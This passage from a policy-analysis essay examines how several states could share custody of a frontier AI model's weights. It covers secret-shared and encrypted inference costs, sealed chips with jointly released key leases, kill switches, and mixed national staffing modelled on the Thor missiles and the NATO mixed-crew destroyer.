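| A | 30 and 50 | 61 and 12 |
| B | 50 and 27 | 12 and 32 |
| C | 27 and 30 | 32 and 61 |

A doesn't know the third number of either set, which could be anything from 0 to 99, so it learns nothing about the weight or the input.

To add the weight and the input, each party adds its share of the weight to its share of the input, without sending anything to the others. The three sums are 91, 62 and 59, which total 212, or 12 after modular reduction.

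Multiplication takes more work. The product (30 + 50 + 27) × (61 + 12 + 32) has nine terms, and each party knows enough to work out three of them:

- A: 30 × 61 + 50 × 61 + 30 × 12 = 5,240, which leaves 40
- B: 50 × 12 + 27 × 12 + 50 × 32 = 2,524, which leaves 24
- C: 27 × 32 + 30 × 32 + 27 × 61 = 3,471, which leaves 71

These add up to 135, or 35, as they should. But each party now has only one of the three numbers and needs two for the next step. Each party therefore adds a random number to its result to disguise it, and sends the disguised result to one neighbour. The random numbers, say 15, 60 and 25, are chosen so that they cancel out. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to run language models. A whole matrix multiplication needs only one such exchange, because each party can add up its products before it sends anything.

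The steps that are neither additions nor multiplications take the most work. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total of the results.

1. They find the highest score and subtract it from all the others. Finding it takes a series of comparisons, and each comparison takes many exchanges because the parties have to work on the binary digits of numbers that none of them can see.
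2. They approximate e to the power x by (1 + x/32)³², which they get by squaring five times in a row. Each squaring is a multiplication and needs its own exchange. A further comparison sets very small results to zero.
3. They add up the results, which is free, compute one divided by the total, and multiply every result by it.

In *Mosformer*, Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) count the rounds of communication an operation takes. A round is a set of messages that must arrive before the parties can continue. One comparison takes 18 rounds in their system and 29 in an earlier system. Dividing 1 by a secret-shared number takes 42 rounds.

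### Computing on encrypted weights

*Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation* (2024) describes the usual purpose of homomorphic encryption, which is to let a company run its model on a customer's text without seeing the text. A joint project would use it to hide the weights instead.

This example again keeps only the last two digits of each result, and the secret key is 23. Encrypting 7 starts with a random number, say 41. Multiplying it by the key gives 943, and adding the last two digits, 43, to 7 gives 50, so the encrypted 7 is the pair (41, 50). With 12 as the random number, the encrypted 5 is (12, 81). Anyone can add the two pairs to get (53, 31). The key holder multiplies 53 by 23 to get 1,219, then subtracts its last two digits, 19, from 31 to get 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

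The members can share the key so that none of them ever holds all of it. Suppose A, B and C hold 60, 45 and 18, which add up to 123, or 23 when only the last two digits are kept. Each member multiplies its part by 53 and publishes the last two digits of the result, which are 80, 85 and 54. These add up to 219, or 19, so the members subtract 19 from 31 and get 12 without rebuilding the key. If they share the key by Shamir's scheme, they can set a threshold for decryption, such as any three of five members.

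Real systems add a small random error to each encrypted number and each published part, because otherwise anyone could solve for the key. The errors grow with every calculation, especially multiplication, and the computer has to stop and reduce them before they make the answer unrecoverable. Reducing the errors is a large part of why the method is slow.

Distance between sites matters less with encrypted weights, since one site can do all the calculations and contact the others only to decrypt each token. If A seized that site, it could not read the weights. But the other members must check what they decrypt, because A could send them an encrypted weight in place of an encrypted token. They could demand a zero-knowledge proof, which would show, without revealing the weights, that the result came from running the agreed model, or they could repeat the calculation themselves. Either would require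 more computation.

Many systems combine the two methods. *Breaking the Layer Barrier*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, reports that designers often use homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and multi-party computation for steps such as softmax, but that converting data between the two creates a lot of network traffic.

### Who may collude, and who may cheat

In the three-party scheme, any two parties can read everything. A has 30 and 50, B has 50 and 27, and together they have all three parts of every weight. Dong and colleagues suggest placing the three parties with different cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and think it reasonable to assume that these companies won't collude. That assumption is much harder to make about governments. Two allied members could combine their shares once, without the third noticing, and each would then have a complete model.

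The protocol sets how many members can collude without being able to recover the weights, and negotiators would have to agree on that number. Raising it makes the model harder to run. If any three of five members can recover the weights under Shamir's scheme, each weight is shared as points on a parabola, one per member. Multiplying two shared values multiplies their parabolas, which gives a curve whose highest power is 4. It takes five points to determine that curve, so all five members must take part. To let any three members run the model, the five can share the weights on straight lines instead, but then any two can recover them. The members can avoid this trade-off by preparing suitable random numbers together beforehand, which is extra work.

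Protocols also differ in how they expect a dishonest party to behave. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may send false numbers or stop taking part. Dong and colleagues assume at most one semi-honest party out of three. That covers a host whose technicians snoop, but not a government that seizes a site and changes its software, which would be a malicious party. Cheng and colleagues allow for one malicious party out of three. The other two can detect false numbers and stop the computation, but they can't force the malicious party to continue, so each host keeps a veto.

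Some faster protocols depend on a trusted dealer, an outsider who hands out random numbers before each computation. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) uses two semi-honest parties and a dealer. A joint project would have to put the dealer in some country, and a dealer that secretly helped one party could expose the other party's numbers. Cheng and colleagues need no dealer because the parties prepare the random numbers for each other and check them.

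If A seized its site under the three-party scheme, it would have only two random-looking numbers for each weight and couldn't recover the model from them. B and C could rebuild the weights within a day and continue the project. This is better for them than pipeline division, where a seizure leaves nobody with a working model. But B and C could also rebuild the weights without any seizure and exclude A.

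### Measured costs

Dong and colleagues report generating a token in under five minutes with a model of 7 billion weights. At five minutes per token, a 500-token reply would take about 42 hours. In their measurements with an eight-token prompt, though, the first new token took 200 seconds and the second another 164. If every later token took as long as the second, the reply would take about 23 hours. The table gives the time to read a prompt, including any preparation beforehand.

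| Test | Model | Tokens in the prompt | Network | Seconds | Gigabytes sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 8 | Local | 200 | 1.8 |
| Zhao and Fang | Llama 2, 7 billion | 512 | Local | 194 | 261 |
| Zhao and Fang | Mixtral, 47 billion | 512 | Local | 668 | 985 |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million | 64 | Local | 72 | 37 |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million | 64 | Wide-area | 853 | 37 |

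The hardware differs a good deal. Dong and colleagues used three cloud servers with 128 virtual processors each, on a network of 20 gigabits per second. Zhao and Fang used two NVIDIA A100 chips connected at 10 gigabytes (80 gigabits) per second. Cheng and colleagues used three machines with 16-core processors. Their local network carried 5 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.4 milliseconds, and their wide-area network carried 0.4 gigabits per second with a delay of 40 milliseconds.

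Zhao and Fang read 64 times as much text as Dong and colleagues in about the same time, on a model of about the same size. Much of this speedup probably comes from the better chips and the weaker assumptions. They also found that a few special tokens, such as full stops and line breaks, cause most of the extreme values in a model. Placing these tokens at the start of every prompt keeps the other values in a narrow range, which reduces the work in the non-linear steps and more than halves the total time for Llama 2. But one party holds the whole model and the other holds only the question, so this is not split custody. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the same arrangement. The members could run similar protocols on secret-shared weights, so the times are still a useful guide.

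BumbleBee also illustrates how slow homomorphic encryption can be. It uses the technique for matrix multiplication and, according to Dong and colleagues, can take more than 13 minutes to produce one token from an eight-token prompt with LLaMA.

Protection against cheating also adds a lot of time. Cheng and colleagues' system answers a GPT-2 prompt on the local network in 5.7 seconds without it and 17.4 seconds with it, not counting preparation. Preparation adds another 55 seconds locally and 11 minutes over the wide-area network, so the protected version takes longer in total than Dong and colleagues' system, which takes 38 seconds. Cheng and colleagues describe the protected version as comparable to or faster than earlier semi-honest systems, but it is faster than Dong and colleagues' only if preparation is excluded. Preparation time matters less for a rare query that the members plan in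 advance than for a model in constant use.

The newest systems improve on these methods, but the published speed-ups are hard to convert into waiting times. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports running up to 18.9 times faster than leading systems that also protect against cheating. Its traffic grows in proportion to the number of parties, whereas traffic in existing frameworks grows with the square of that number, so going from three parties to nine would triple the traffic instead of multiplying it by nine. *FuseFSS* automatically turns different non-linear steps into a small set of reusable ones and reports faster results on GPT-style models, but it relies on two servers that don't collude.

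*PermLLM* (2024) claims to run a large language model much faster, in under three seconds over a wide-area network. It combines secret sharing with random permutation, which scrambles the order of some intermediate numbers so that a party can process them openly. But Ritual's *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models* announces an attack that recovers the hidden text almost perfectly within minutes. Ritual is a company with its own alternative to promote, and its attack recovers the text rather than the weights. However, a member who could read the inputs and outputs of a matrix multiplication could solve for the weights. A joint project would therefore have to hide the activations, as these intermediate numbers are called, even if it let members see the questions put to the model.

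### What distance adds

Cheng and colleagues also tested a small twelve-layer transformer of the original 2017 design. Running it took 5,278 rounds, which lasted 18 seconds on a local network with a delay of half a millisecond and 52 seconds on a slower line with a delay of 4 milliseconds.

A message takes about 30 milliseconds to cross 6,000 km of Atlantic fibre. At one crossing per round, 5,278 rounds would take at least 158 seconds, regardless of chip speed or bandwidth. If the parties had to wait for a reply in each round, the delay would double.

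If the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of layers, a 60-layer model would need about 26,000 rounds per token, or 13 minutes of waiting. A 500-token reply would take over four and a half days, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take three months. The five-site pipeline needs about 17 minutes for the same 10,000 tokens, even with a loop of 20,000 km.

Many conversations can share the same rounds, so the delay slows each answer without limiting how many the project can produce. Better protocols could also greatly reduce the delay. Lv and colleagues keep the number of rounds constant once the question has arrived and report that distance has little effect. With ten rounds per layer, the delay for a 60-layer model would be 18 seconds per token across the Atlantic.

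### Training

Dong and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Zhao and Fang all start with a trained model. Secure training is also possible in principle, since it uses the same kinds of calculation as running a model, and Zhao and Fang cite Orca, a 2024 system that does it on graphics chips. But none of these results suggest that secure training could work for a frontier model.

In their own measurements, reading 512 tokens with Llama 2 took 194 seconds, or 0.38 seconds per token. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic, so training on 17 trillion tokens would take one pair of A100s about 600,000 years. With 100,000 pairs it would take about six years, for a model with only 7 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would take those pairs more than 800 years at the same rate. Newer chips would shorten this, but not by enough to make training practical.

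The members would therefore have to train the model another way, probably as a pipeline, and split it into shares afterwards. Each site could split its own block into shares and send them to the others, but nobody could check that it had deleted the original.

### Which uses could bear the cost

Serving a frontier model to governments this way is out of reach at present. In Zhao and Fang's test, each token of the prompt caused about half a gigabyte of traffic. If generating a token causes as much traffic, generating a million tokens a second with a model of 7 billion weights would need about 4 million gigabits per second. By comparison, the pipeline needs 260 gigabits per second across each border to serve a trillion-weight model at that speed. Cheng and colleagues call running modern language models under cryptography "impractical at present".

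A rare query that the members authorise together is more plausible. If time and traffic grow in proportion to the number of weights, reading a 512-token prompt with a trillion-weight model would take about four hours on Zhao and Fang's hardware and generate 21 terabytes of traffic. Sending that much data over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take nearly five hours. Governments might accept such a wait for a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether a proposed experiment is dangerous, and they could shorten it with more chips and faster lines. But current models often give their best answers only after thousands of tokens of reasoning, which a one-word reply would exclude.

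The method is most practical for small models. With a model the size of GPT-2, three members could classify a short text in about a minute on a local network, or about fifteen minutes over long distances. If one member cheated, the other two could detect it and stop, but would get no answer. Most small models are not worth this trouble, because any member could train its own. An exception would be a model trained on secrets that the members won't show each other, such as a filter that recognises weapons designs. The members could use it to check requests to the main model if they could wait fifteen minutes for each check.

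## Sealed chips, jointly released keys and kill switches

Cryptography can hide the weights from a host, but it makes every calculation much slower. Sealed chips work at close to normal speed because they compute on readable weights inside a protected area. They encrypt everything outside that area, so even the machine's operators can't read the weights. Cloud companies already sell this as "confidential computing" to customers who want to keep their data from the cloud company. In today's servers, the protected area usually covers part of an ordinary Intel or AMD processor and the NVIDIA chips attached to it.

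### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose the five members store the encrypted weights at every site and divide the key so that any three members together can release it. They would start the model at A's site as follows.

1. The chips switch on and load their firmware, the built-in software that controls them.
2. The processor loads the program that will run the model and computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
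3. The protected area creates a pair of keys for this session. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the protected area has the private key that decrypts it.
4. Each member sends a random number. The server answers with an attestation, a signed statement that contains the random number, the public key, the program's fingerprint and the identity of the chips. The random number shows that the statement is new.
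5. The members check the signature against the chip makers' certificates, and the fingerprint against that of the program they approved.
6. B, C and D encrypt their shares of the key with the public key and send them. The protected area combines the shares and decrypts the weights.

A can't read the shares that its cables carry. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that NVIDIA fuses an identity key into each chip and that the chip runs only firmware NVIDIA has signed. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of protected servers, uses a single service to check the evidence from the processor and the AI chips together. In a joint project, each member would want to run its own check before releasing a share.

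The members also have to trust the program they approve. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. If the program has a flaw that lets a user extract the weights, even a perfectly sealed chip won't protect them. Each member would therefore have to inspect the source code, build the program independently and compare fingerprints, and repeat this after every update.

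Sealed chips could also make viable the cheapest way to train across countries, in which every site holds the whole model. The sites would train inside sealed chips, save only encrypted checkpoints, and merge their updates on a sealed synchronizer. If A then seized its site, it would have a fifth of the chips and a checkpoint it couldn't read. The other four would still have the model and enough key shares to decrypt it.

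### Keys that expire

Sealing the chips doesn't stop A from using a model that is already running. If A seized the building an hour after the members released the key, A could keep querying the model on those chips.

The members can prevent this by releasing the key on a lease. The approved program runs for, say, 24 hours and then erases the key and the weights from the chips unless three members have signed a renewal. After a seizure by A, the other four members only have to stop signing. A can sign for itself, but it would need signatures from two other members to keep the model running.

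In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think new firmware could make existing chips require occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator. This would go further than a lease on the weights, because a seized chip would eventually become unusable for any purpose.

A would probably act just after a renewal. With a fifth of the chips in the earlier example, it could generate up to 102 billion tokens in a day, or about 4 billion in an hour. A shorter lease therefore limits what A gains but gives the members less time to fix an accidental fault. The renewal is a very short message, so the members could send it by satellite if a cable broke.

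The lease also needs a clock that A can't slow down. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among their requirements. The members could instead license a fixed number of tokens, which the program can count without a clock.

Restarting the servers wouldn't help A. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the keys that protect a chip's memory are lost when the chip resets, so A would have to ask the members to release the model key again. A legitimate restart causes little delay. Once the members have sent their shares, eight chips could together load a terabyte of weights in under a minute at the speeds measured in 2026.

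### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with and without protection. Protection did not slow arithmetic inside the chips. It slowed the server because data moving between chips had to be encrypted and because each instruction sent to the chips took about 12 microseconds longer. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of the second delay. Without such adjustments, one chip lost 34–39% of its output.

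Results were worse on earlier chips and for other kinds of work. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested a single chip of the previous generation. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory, which meant encrypting and decrypting the weights each time. Lee, Wang and colleagues (*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, 2025) trained models on several chips that exchanged many small encrypted messages.

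| Test | Chips | Work | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | Serving a model of 229 billion weights | 1.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Serving the same model | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Training a model of 41 billion weights | 13% more time, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | 1 H100 | Serving models of 7 and 30 billion weights | 18% and 21% less output |
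| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Serving several models in turn | 31–41% less output |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | Training GPT-2-XL | 42 times as long, or 3 times after tuning |

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but they report unflattering figures for untuned software and explain the source of each overhead. If their training result held for a whole project, a 100-day run would take 113 days.

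Asad and Grunseid's result may not hold at larger scale, because they tested only one server. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers of eight chips each. With protection on, a chip has to send data to the network through the server's processor instead of directly. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows the system, and a new standard that would remove the detour needs hardware and drivers that are not yet available for their system. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that a whole rack of the company's newer Vera Rubin chips performs nearly as well with encryption as without it. Even if that is right, a frontier training run needs many racks, and none of these tests covers a run of that size.

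A finished model is much easier to seal than a training run. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fit into a single server of eight B200s, which have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each. The members could therefore seal the finished model with an overhead of a few per cent, probably years before they could seal the training.

The member states would have to specify which protection they meant. On eight-chip servers of the older Hopper generation, NVIDIA removed the encryption between chips to improve performance. A treaty that required only "confidential computing" would allow such a server.

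### A host with the machine in its hands

Makers designed these protections mainly to stop remote attackers and malicious software. A host that seized its site would have physical access to the machine, as much time as it wanted, and probably a national laboratory to help.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's protection covers "basic physical attacks" but not sophisticated ones. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of NVIDIA's system, also leaves attacks that open the chip's package out of scope. The AMD primer explains that customers usually don't trust the cloud company's software or administrators, but do trust the company not to physically attack the running hardware. This assumption is reasonable for a company whose business depends on its reputation. In a joint project, it would require the members to trust the host not to make the physical attacks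 they fear.

In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access could defeat the protection in current Intel and AMD servers without the resources of a state. SecurityWeek reports that one of these findings also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips, which relies on the processor beside them. Intel says in its notice about that finding, *TEE.fail* (2025), that such attacks remain outside what its product promises to stop. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replies that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to protect against. A joint project has to apply Schneier's standard, however Intel defines its product. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix in 2026.

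The findings matter even if A never openly seizes anything, because an attacker who obtains the key that signs attestations can make an unprotected machine look sealed. The members would then send their shares to that machine without noticing anything wrong.

A also needs to compromise only one server, because a single server can hold the whole model and A can copy the weights from it. A few compromised chips among 100,000 would hardly matter if the members were using sealed chips to check how much training each country did. A's technicians would have good excuses to handle the hardware. If each chip fails once a year, as in Google's simulations, a site with 100,000 chips has about 270 failures a day. The members could require that failed chips never leave the site intact, and foreign staff could watch the repairs.

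Sakurai proposes that the organisation guarding a machine should certify it, so that customers can avoid machines in unknown hands. The scheme assumes that this organisation won't attack the hardware itself. If member A guards the machine, the certificate shows the other members only that their weights are in A's building.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

The main reply to this objection is better packaging. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to put each AI chip, its memory and a small supervising processor into a sealed enclosure. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The modules that guard the internet's root key already work this way, but they are small devices that staff rarely switch on. An AI chip runs hot all day and needs cooling, power and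 very fast connections through the enclosure wall.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between enclosures that only show signs of tampering and those that react to it. Visible signs may deter a government that wants to comply with the treaty, or at least appear to. They would not stop a host that has already seized the site, so a joint project would need enclosures that react.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chipmakers build such enclosures into their chips, it will take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work until the new chips displace the old ones at the frontier. Fitting enclosures to finished chips would be faster, but an attacker could more easily separate the added parts from the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, and perhaps 20% with strong political support. Even a 20% increase seems small compared with the harm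 of losing the model.

The enclosure would only have to keep A out of a running chip until the lease ends, which makes it much easier to design. If the lease lasts a day and the chip reliably erases its memory when the lease ends, A has a day to break in. After that, the chip contains nothing worth taking, and A would have to break the encryption or train its own model.

But A can prepare for years before that day. If the project uses chips that anyone can buy, A's laboratory can practise on identical ones. The project could order special chips, but the members would rightly demand samples to open and inspect for hidden backdoors, and A would be entitled to samples too. Practice might cut the delay from an enclosure from months to hours. Nobody outside A would know whether it had, so the other members could not safely count on the delay.

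### Who holds the root keys

Everything above relies on the chip makers. They certify the keys that sign the attestations, and they sign the firmware. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American, so the US government could order them to certify a machine that isn't sealed, or to sign firmware that lets the operator read the weights. After the order to Anthropic in June 2026, the other members would have to take this possibility seriously.

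Under Forethought's plan, the United States would therefore have a possible way round the lock meant to restrain it, on top of its share of the votes and chips. If it obtained a readable copy this way, there would be no seized building or missing share to alert the other founders. They would need strong evidence that American companies had no such power, and a way to check that evidence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls NVIDIA's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

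The members could reduce this advantage in several ways, though each leaves some of it in place.

- They could add a certificate of their own. Sakurai's method allows any organisation to certify individual processors on top of the maker's certificate. If the members signed jointly, a newly forged machine would fail the check. But the maker could still change the firmware on a machine that the members had already certified.
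- They could take control of updates. Petrie and Aarne want the supervising processor to accept new rules only when enough of the agreed parties approve, and they want its design to be open to outside inspection. The AI chip next to it would probably remain proprietary.
- They could build separate, simpler checking hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose narrow-purpose devices in data centres and a further data centre that the states verify together. They think this could work within a few years of serious effort. Such a centre could also issue the leases, but the devices would have to control what leaves the AI chips and not just observe it.

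*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats international trust in the hardware as a precondition for states to use it. Members of a joint project should therefore probably inspect the chips' design and watch their manufacture before putting any weights on them.

### Four things a kill switch can do

The term "kill switch" covers several actions with very different consequences.

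| Action | Can the members undo it? | What the host loses | What the host may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Yes, within hours | Use of the site until it restores power | The chips and stored files |
| Withhold the keys | Yes, by renewing them | Use of the sealed model | The chips, for other work |
| Erase the weights | Only from copies elsewhere | The copies that the command reaches | The chips and any hidden copy |
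| Destroy the chips | No | The means to train and run models at the site | Any readable copy it has already moved |

Cutting the power is the weakest of these measures against a host, because the host controls its own grid and can bring in generators. It is more effective if the chips are sealed, because sealed chips lose their temporary keys when the power goes out and need the members' permission to start the model again.

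Destroying the chips denies A the most, but at great expense. In Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt training run, the racks of chips cost $150 billion. If they were split equally among five sites, a command to destroy the chips at one site would destroy $30 billion of equipment. The threat might deter a seizure if A believed the command would arrive.

A kill switch triggered by a signal fails if the host, member A, first cuts the cable and blocks the radio. An expiring key avoids this problem because A needs a message from the other members to keep going. The members could apply the same principle to the chips by making them lock when a regular signal stops. Making the chips destroy themselves instead would be rash, since a long network failure could then ruin a site that nobody had attacked.

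### Who may pull it

If any founder can trigger the kill switch alone, A can't avoid a shutdown by winning over some of the others. But any founder can then halt the project, or threaten to, over an unrelated dispute. A lease that all the founders must renew has the same effect.

Requiring every founder to renew also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Suppose each of nine founders has a renewal system that is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. A site that stopped whenever any of the nine was down would be offline for about a month a year. If it needed only six of the nine to keep running, it would be offline for less than a minute a year. A one-day lease would cover most short faults under either rule, but it would not stop a founder from refusing on purpose.

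False alarms are harder to prevent, because the early signs of a seizure may look like a fire, a cable fault or a police visit about something else. The members could require less agreement for responses that are easier to reverse. Any founder might be allowed to pause a site for a day, a few times a year, while erasing weights would require a larger group to agree. The project would then lose a day's work to a false alarm. A founder could still time its pause to do the most damage, such as during another member's military crisis.

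A hostile state might also gain control of a kill switch. If nine leaders each hold one, that state has nine offices to hack or bribe, and stopping the project may suit it almost as well as stealing the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* avoids this danger by keeping the tamper response entirely inside the enclosure, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A joint project could combine the two approaches by withholding keys remotely and leaving the enclosure to destroy the chips if someone tries to open it.

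This would also remove a danger posed by the members themselves. Suppose every member had a switch that could destroy the chips at any site. Member A could disconnect the switch at its own site, seize the site, and destroy the chips in B, C, D and E. A would then hold all the project's remaining compute, the reverse of the balance that the planners of 1946 wanted. If the switch only withheld keys, and any three members could renew them, A could not shut the others down.

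Any kill switch the members choose works only on the project's own machines. If A has already broken into one sealed server and copied the weights, it can run the model on sixteen chips elsewhere.

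## Mixed national staffs at every site

A foreign engineer working in A's machine hall might see A's technicians carry off a sealed server, a removal that no kill switch would detect. Foreign staff can watch for trouble, withhold their help and take their knowledge home, but the government they are guarding against can arrest them.

### What foreign staff can do

Foreign staff can notice preparations that sensors don't measure, such as a change of guards at the gate, local colleagues all taking leave in the same week, or an order for far more spare parts than the site needs. A could arrest them before they report what they have seen. But if they call home at fixed times, a missed call raises the alarm, and a harmless-sounding code word can reveal that a caller is under duress. Foreign staff are less likely to notice someone secretly copying the weights, because the transfer may look like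 ordinary traffic.

Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool AI resources quite verifiable even today, because joint institutions usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing what they share. Observers would provide some of that information, but they can't stop a host that is willing to be caught misusing the shared resources.

Staff can also refuse to act, whereas a machine will run commands from anyone with a valid login. But A can threaten staff who refuse, or bypass them if someone else can do the job.

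A foreign engineer might hold one of two keys to the weights, but if she carries it, the host state can seize it by arresting her. It is safer to keep the key in her own capital and have her report what she sees at the site. Officials at home can then use her reports to decide whether to renew the site's lease on the weights.

A foreign staff member at a site could disable equipment faster than officials abroad could agree to withhold a key. But she would have only minutes before the host country arrested her, and she might be reacting to a false alarm. Her government could also order the same sabotage during an ordinary dispute.

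Foreign staff can leave with knowledge the host needs. The host can detain them, but a detained engineer may work slowly or make deliberate mistakes that the host's own staff can't recognise.

### A rota for five members

A post that must be staffed around the clock has 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year. A person who works 220 shifts a year, allowing for holidays, training and illness, covers about a fifth of them, so each post needs five people.

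The lightest arrangement is to post observers at A's site who may go anywhere on it. Keeping two observers from different states on duty at all times takes ten people.

Under two-person control, A's staff run the site, but certain tasks need a second person from another state. If those tasks are loading keys, changing software and opening servers, three foreigners must be on duty at all times, which takes 15 people. Each must know the task well enough to recognise a trick.

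In a fully mixed team, no nationality can run the site alone. Two specialities are enough for this if A and B supply all the staff for one and C, D and E supply all the staff for the other. But A could then run the site with just one of C, D or E. If the members want any three nationalities to be able to run the site, but no two, they need one speciality for each of the ten pairs of members, staffed only by the other three. The pipeline with ten blocks follows the same logic. The specialities might be power, cooling, networks, storage, chip repair, firmware, scheduling software, training code, key handling and monitoring of the model.

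If each member fills one post in each of the ten specialities, the site needs 50 people, ten from each member. Member A has nationals working in only six of the specialities.

| Arrangement | Foreign staff at A's site | Foreign staff at all five sites | Specialities the foreigners cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two observers on duty | 10 | 50 | 1, general knowledge of the site |
| Two-person control of three tasks | 15 | 75 | 3 |
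| Fully mixed team | 40 | 200 | 10 |

These are minimum numbers. If a site with 100,000 chips has 270 failures a day and each repair takes an hour, it would need about 56 foreign staff just to watch every repair.

The fully mixed team is also a safeguard only if A can't find the missing skills elsewhere. Any industrial country has electricians and cooling engineers, so lacking those two specialities would delay A by hours at most. A could also secretly train its own people for the four jobs it doesn't fill.

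Detention weakens this arrangement further. Each of those four specialities has five foreigners, and A needs help from only one in each. If each foreigner has an independent 20% chance of giving in, A has about a 20% chance of getting all four skills. If each has a 50% chance, A succeeds 88% of the time. Extra staff in those specialities would make the site more reliable in normal times, but would give A more people to threaten.

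### The two keys of the Thor missiles

Britain and the United States used a two-country form of two-person control for the 60 Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain from 1958. Both governments had to agree to a launch. The US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) provided that the two leaders would speak to each other personally before deciding.

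*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how British crews operated the missiles at the launch sites while American officers had custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

The planners first intended to store the warheads separately. Making the missiles ready would then have taken 57 hours with the warheads at the Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours with them at the main missile bases. With the warheads already fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the two sides decided to fit the warheads to the missiles.

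From then on, American custody depended largely on the second key. US Secretary of State Christian Herter was warned that if holding one firing key amounted to exclusive custody, Britain could claim it too. A joint AI project would face the same choice of whether to keep the key to the weights in distant capitals or at the site, where the model could be restarted sooner.

The second key also had a technical fault. In 1960, a British launch officer leaned on the American keyway and accidentally armed a missile. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis. They think it almost inconceivable that the Americans could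 have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch.

The host's veto was thus stronger than the guest's, but a joint project needs the guest's to be stronger. Thor showed that officers from two countries could keep missiles ready together for several years. Britain never tried to take an American officer's key, so Thor could not show what one American officer would have done if the British government had wanted it.

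### A destroyer with seven nationalities

The United States proposed a much larger experiment in the early 1960s. NATO's multilateral force would have had 25 ships, each with eight Polaris nuclear missiles and a crew from several countries. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* recommended a trial on an American guided-missile destroyer to find out whether such crews could work. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Greece and Turkey had asked to take part, the Dutch were undecided, and Belgium had declined. The White House approved the trial on 20 January 1964.

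The ship, soon renamed USS Claude V. Ricketts, had a mixed crew from June 1964 to the end of 1965. thebignickel.navy's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* describes a typical watch on the bridge, with an Italian officer in charge, a Dutch deputy, a German at the wheel and a British boatswain's mate. Everyone used English. The men bunked with their work group rather than with their countrymen, and the captain settled disciplinary cases with the senior officer from the offender's country.

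In theory, no country could supply more than 40% of a department. But 174 of the crew were American, including the captain and the executive officer, and a newspaper report in Papers Past puts the whole crew at 300. The Americans therefore exceeded the limit in at least some departments and might have been able to sail the ship alone.

The crew also seems to have lost its Turkish members. An American electrician on thebignickel.navy's crew list recalls coming aboard in February 1965 to replace one of them, and the newspaper's list of nationalities that July doesn't include Turkey. The ship kept operating without trouble, at least partly because the United States could supply replacements. In a joint AI project, the host would be best placed to supply them.

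After five months in the Mediterranean, the captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, said he was even more convinced that mixed crews were militarily feasible. Navy Secretary Paul Nitze said the trial had "singularly achieved" its objective. Priest (2005), in *'In Common Cause'*, judges it a considerable success but finds inherent long-term disadvantages in running a ship with a mixed crew.

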